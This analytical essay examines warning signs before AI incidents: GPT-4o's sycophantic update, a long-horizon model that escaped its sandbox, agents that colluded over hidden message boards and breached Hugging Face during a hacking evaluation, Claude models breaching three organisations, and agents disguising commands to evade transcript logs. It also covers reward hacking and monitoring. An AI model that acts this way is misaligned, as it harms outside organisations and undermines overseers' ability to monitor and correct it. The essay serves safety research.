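The warning that OpenAI overlooked in April 2025 came from testers' impressions of the model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. Before launch, the update did well on the company's standard tests, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems but had no sycophancy test in its launch process.

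OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts. It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI trained the update partly with a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and it also uses such ratings to judge its trials with small groups of users. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in these trials even if it isn't a better assistant. The testers' impressions were less susceptible to this problem.

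One case doesn't make testers' doubts a reliable indicator. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it has not said whether testers had similar doubts about the others. If they found something slightly off every time, their doubts couldn't distinguish a bad update from a good one. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when trials with users look good. To learn how often those signals are right, it would have to record them for every release before anyone knows the outcome.

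### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a series of near misses that year with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to post them there, whereas earlier models had given up.

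OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. After restoring limited access, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards for several weeks. That is encouraging, but the period was short, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear which of them helped or whether the new tests predict anything.

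OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, its investigators found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach happened during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

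OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report show that people had seen several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did | Time before the breach began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team observed this, but the leaders who later handled the July alert did not know about the board | About six weeks |
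| 27 June | A security alert about activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue | 14 days |
| 5 July | An alert after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service | Engineers repaired the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 days |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day | 8 days after |

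Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The 27 June responders had recognised that agents were using a message board, but this knowledge did not reach the leaders who dealt with the 5 July alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says that they "should have". METR can't confirm who knew what, because its work did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation process.

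OpenAI found other warnings only afterwards, when it searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. During that run, the model increasingly probed its environment for weaknesses. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Someone who tracked the total and assumed a fixed ratio like Heinrich's would have expected no increase in serious cases.

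A near miss in training can also make the same failure more likely to recur, which a workplace near miss usually doesn't. When a model cheats during reinforcement learning and earns a high score, training makes it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found cases in which agents were rewarded for breaking into parts of their environment, and it thinks this may have contributed to their later behaviour. A developer who finds such a case should therefore repair the task before training continues, even if no harm has resulted.

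These warnings preceded a failure in testing, not in a release. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, and it ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency to compromise outside systems, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part in the breach, but its behaviour there is weak evidence of how often it would do the same in ordinary use.

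### Breaches that came to light by searching

Anthropic learned about its own breaches after OpenAI disclosed one. Fortune (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

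Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July and suspended all its cyber evaluations that day after finding signs of internet access. By 24 July, it had identified all three incidents. The earliest was from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan Ho-him, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs. With three breaches, that is about one in 47,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4 and 6 breaches per 100,000 runs. With so few breaches, Anthropic could not use the count to tell whether one model was more dangerous than another. Counting the runs that reached the internet without doing harm might be more informative, if those runs had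 the same causes as the breaches.

The causes at the two companies appear to differ. Anthropic's models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. A count of "escapes from a test environment" would combine these problems, even though clearer boundaries might solve the first and do little about the second. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedies address its causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

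Stored transcripts made both companies' reviews possible, but agents may learn to alter them. METR found that in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, although only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. If agents got better at this, near misses could become more common while the recorded number fell.

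### Warnings that nothing followed

OpenAI's alerts look significant in hindsight, but the company doesn't report how many similar alerts were false alarms. It says its current monitor, which reads models' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it gives no false alarm rate with that claim. Its retrospective reviews also used monitoring that it had improved with what it learned from the incident, so their results are not a fair test of what it would have noticed at the time.

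Some warning signs are too common to be useful by themselves. OpenAI says that all current frontier language models engage in reward hacking, but very few are known to have broken into another company. For example, nothing worse is known to have followed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. The severity and direction of the cheating may be more informative than its presence, but nobody appears to have compared them between training runs that led to serious incidents and those that did not.

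Comparisons within the Hugging Face incident are better. About 58% of the agents that used the message board went on to join the attack, so using the board was a strong sign that an agent might join. But the agents persuaded and instructed one another, so the incident is closer to one event than to 1,200 independent ones.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so a never-solved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI could have identified these tasks in advance from its own records, but it noticed the pattern only afterwards and would need to check it on another test. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to join the board, so a developer could start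 by watching long runs on tasks that no model has solved.

A weak warning can still justify a pause. Suppose that a breach is 500 times as harmful as pausing a test for a day. If the pause would prevent the breach, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 in 500. The 27 June alert would then have justified a pause even if 99% of such alerts were harmless. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

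According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, ahead of a planned October release, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision may well have been right, but nobody will now see how the model would have behaved in use. The same problem arises whenever people act on a warning.

### Testing time, late changes and open findings

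Other proposed indicators describe the company's work instead of the model's behaviour. In Windows Vista, organisational metrics were good at identifying defective parts of the program, so it is reasonable to look for similar metrics in AI releases. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose a list of indicators that includes how long reviewers spend on each case and how often people report near misses. They call these "illustrative rather than universally validated", and leave future research to test whether they help.

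| Process signal | Why it might give warning | Published evidence from AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for testing | Testers find fewer defects when they are rushed | No apparent test |
| Pace of releases | The developer has less time to learn from the last release | No apparent test |
| Number of changes combined before launch | Changes that are harmless separately may interact | One case, GPT-4o |
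| Unresolved findings | Known problems may recur in use | One case, Hugging Face, where the signal might have misled |
| Review time, and how often reviewers override or escalate | Hurried reviewers may approve what they should question | Proposed, no apparent test |
| Near-miss reporting rate | It may show both how often things go wrong and how willing people are to report them | Proposed, no apparent test |

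The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some models from months to days. The sycophancy failure came later that month, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so running the same tests for longer would not have revealed it. With more time, though, the experts who thought something was off might have worked out what it was.

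Longer testing could be associated with more failures rather than fewer if a developer spends longest testing the releases that worry it most. The pace of releases can also mislead, because twelve releases a year will produce more failures than six even if all are equally safe. A fair comparison would use failures per release over a fixed period.

The number of changes combined in an update has slightly more support as a leading indicator. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. It initially assessed that each change in the April 2025 update had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Ten changes form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so possible interactions grow much faster than the number of changes. But OpenAI also evaluates the combined model, and it doesn't report how many changes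 went into the updates that caused no trouble.

A count of unresolved findings has similar weaknesses to BP's count of overdue inspections. After the 5 July alert, OpenAI removed the agents' access, repaired the service and restarted the evaluations two days later. Many tracking systems would have recorded that finding as closed, but by 8 July the agents had built another message board. Engineers had repaired the weakness they knew about and left the agents' behaviour unchanged, so the number of open findings might have fallen just before the breach. Counting findings that recur after they are closed would be more informative.

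Several of Kasneci and Kasneci's indicators are hard to interpret even if a company measures them accurately. As they point out, reviewers may approve nearly everything because the model is excellent or because they have stopped paying attention. They suggest measuring how many planted errors the reviewers catch, which would help distinguish the two. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors and find 20 real ones, there were probably about 25 real errors, assuming the planted ones were equally hard to spot. A developer could use the same method to correct its count of near misses when monitoring improves from one release to the next.

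Process signals will take a long time to test, because most of them give only one number per release, and a developer will probably change its testing methods before it has many releases to compare.

### Key risk indicators

The term "key risk indicator" comes from fields such as banking, where a manager might track staff turnover or failed transactions as a sign that losses are becoming more likely. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers pair each indicator with a measurement of their safeguards. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the safeguards must reach a specified level before work continues.

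The capability thresholds in many companies' safety policies work in a similar way. Developers have a lot of data on how models score on the underlying tests, but these scores measure capability, not how often a model will misbehave in use. When the Hugging Face breach occurred, OpenAI was running one of these tests to find out how capable its models were at hacking and what safeguards they needed.

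OpenAI is now adding thresholds based on behaviour. Its plan includes rules for when staff must escalate attempts to get around security boundaries or unauthorised coordination between agents, and levels of misbehaviour at which it will intervene during training. Some data supports these indicators, because both behaviours became more frequent or more serious in training before the breach. But the published trends come from training that contributed to a model already known to have caused an incident. OpenAI could check whether the same behaviours also rose in training for models that caused no incident by running the same monitor over their stored training records.
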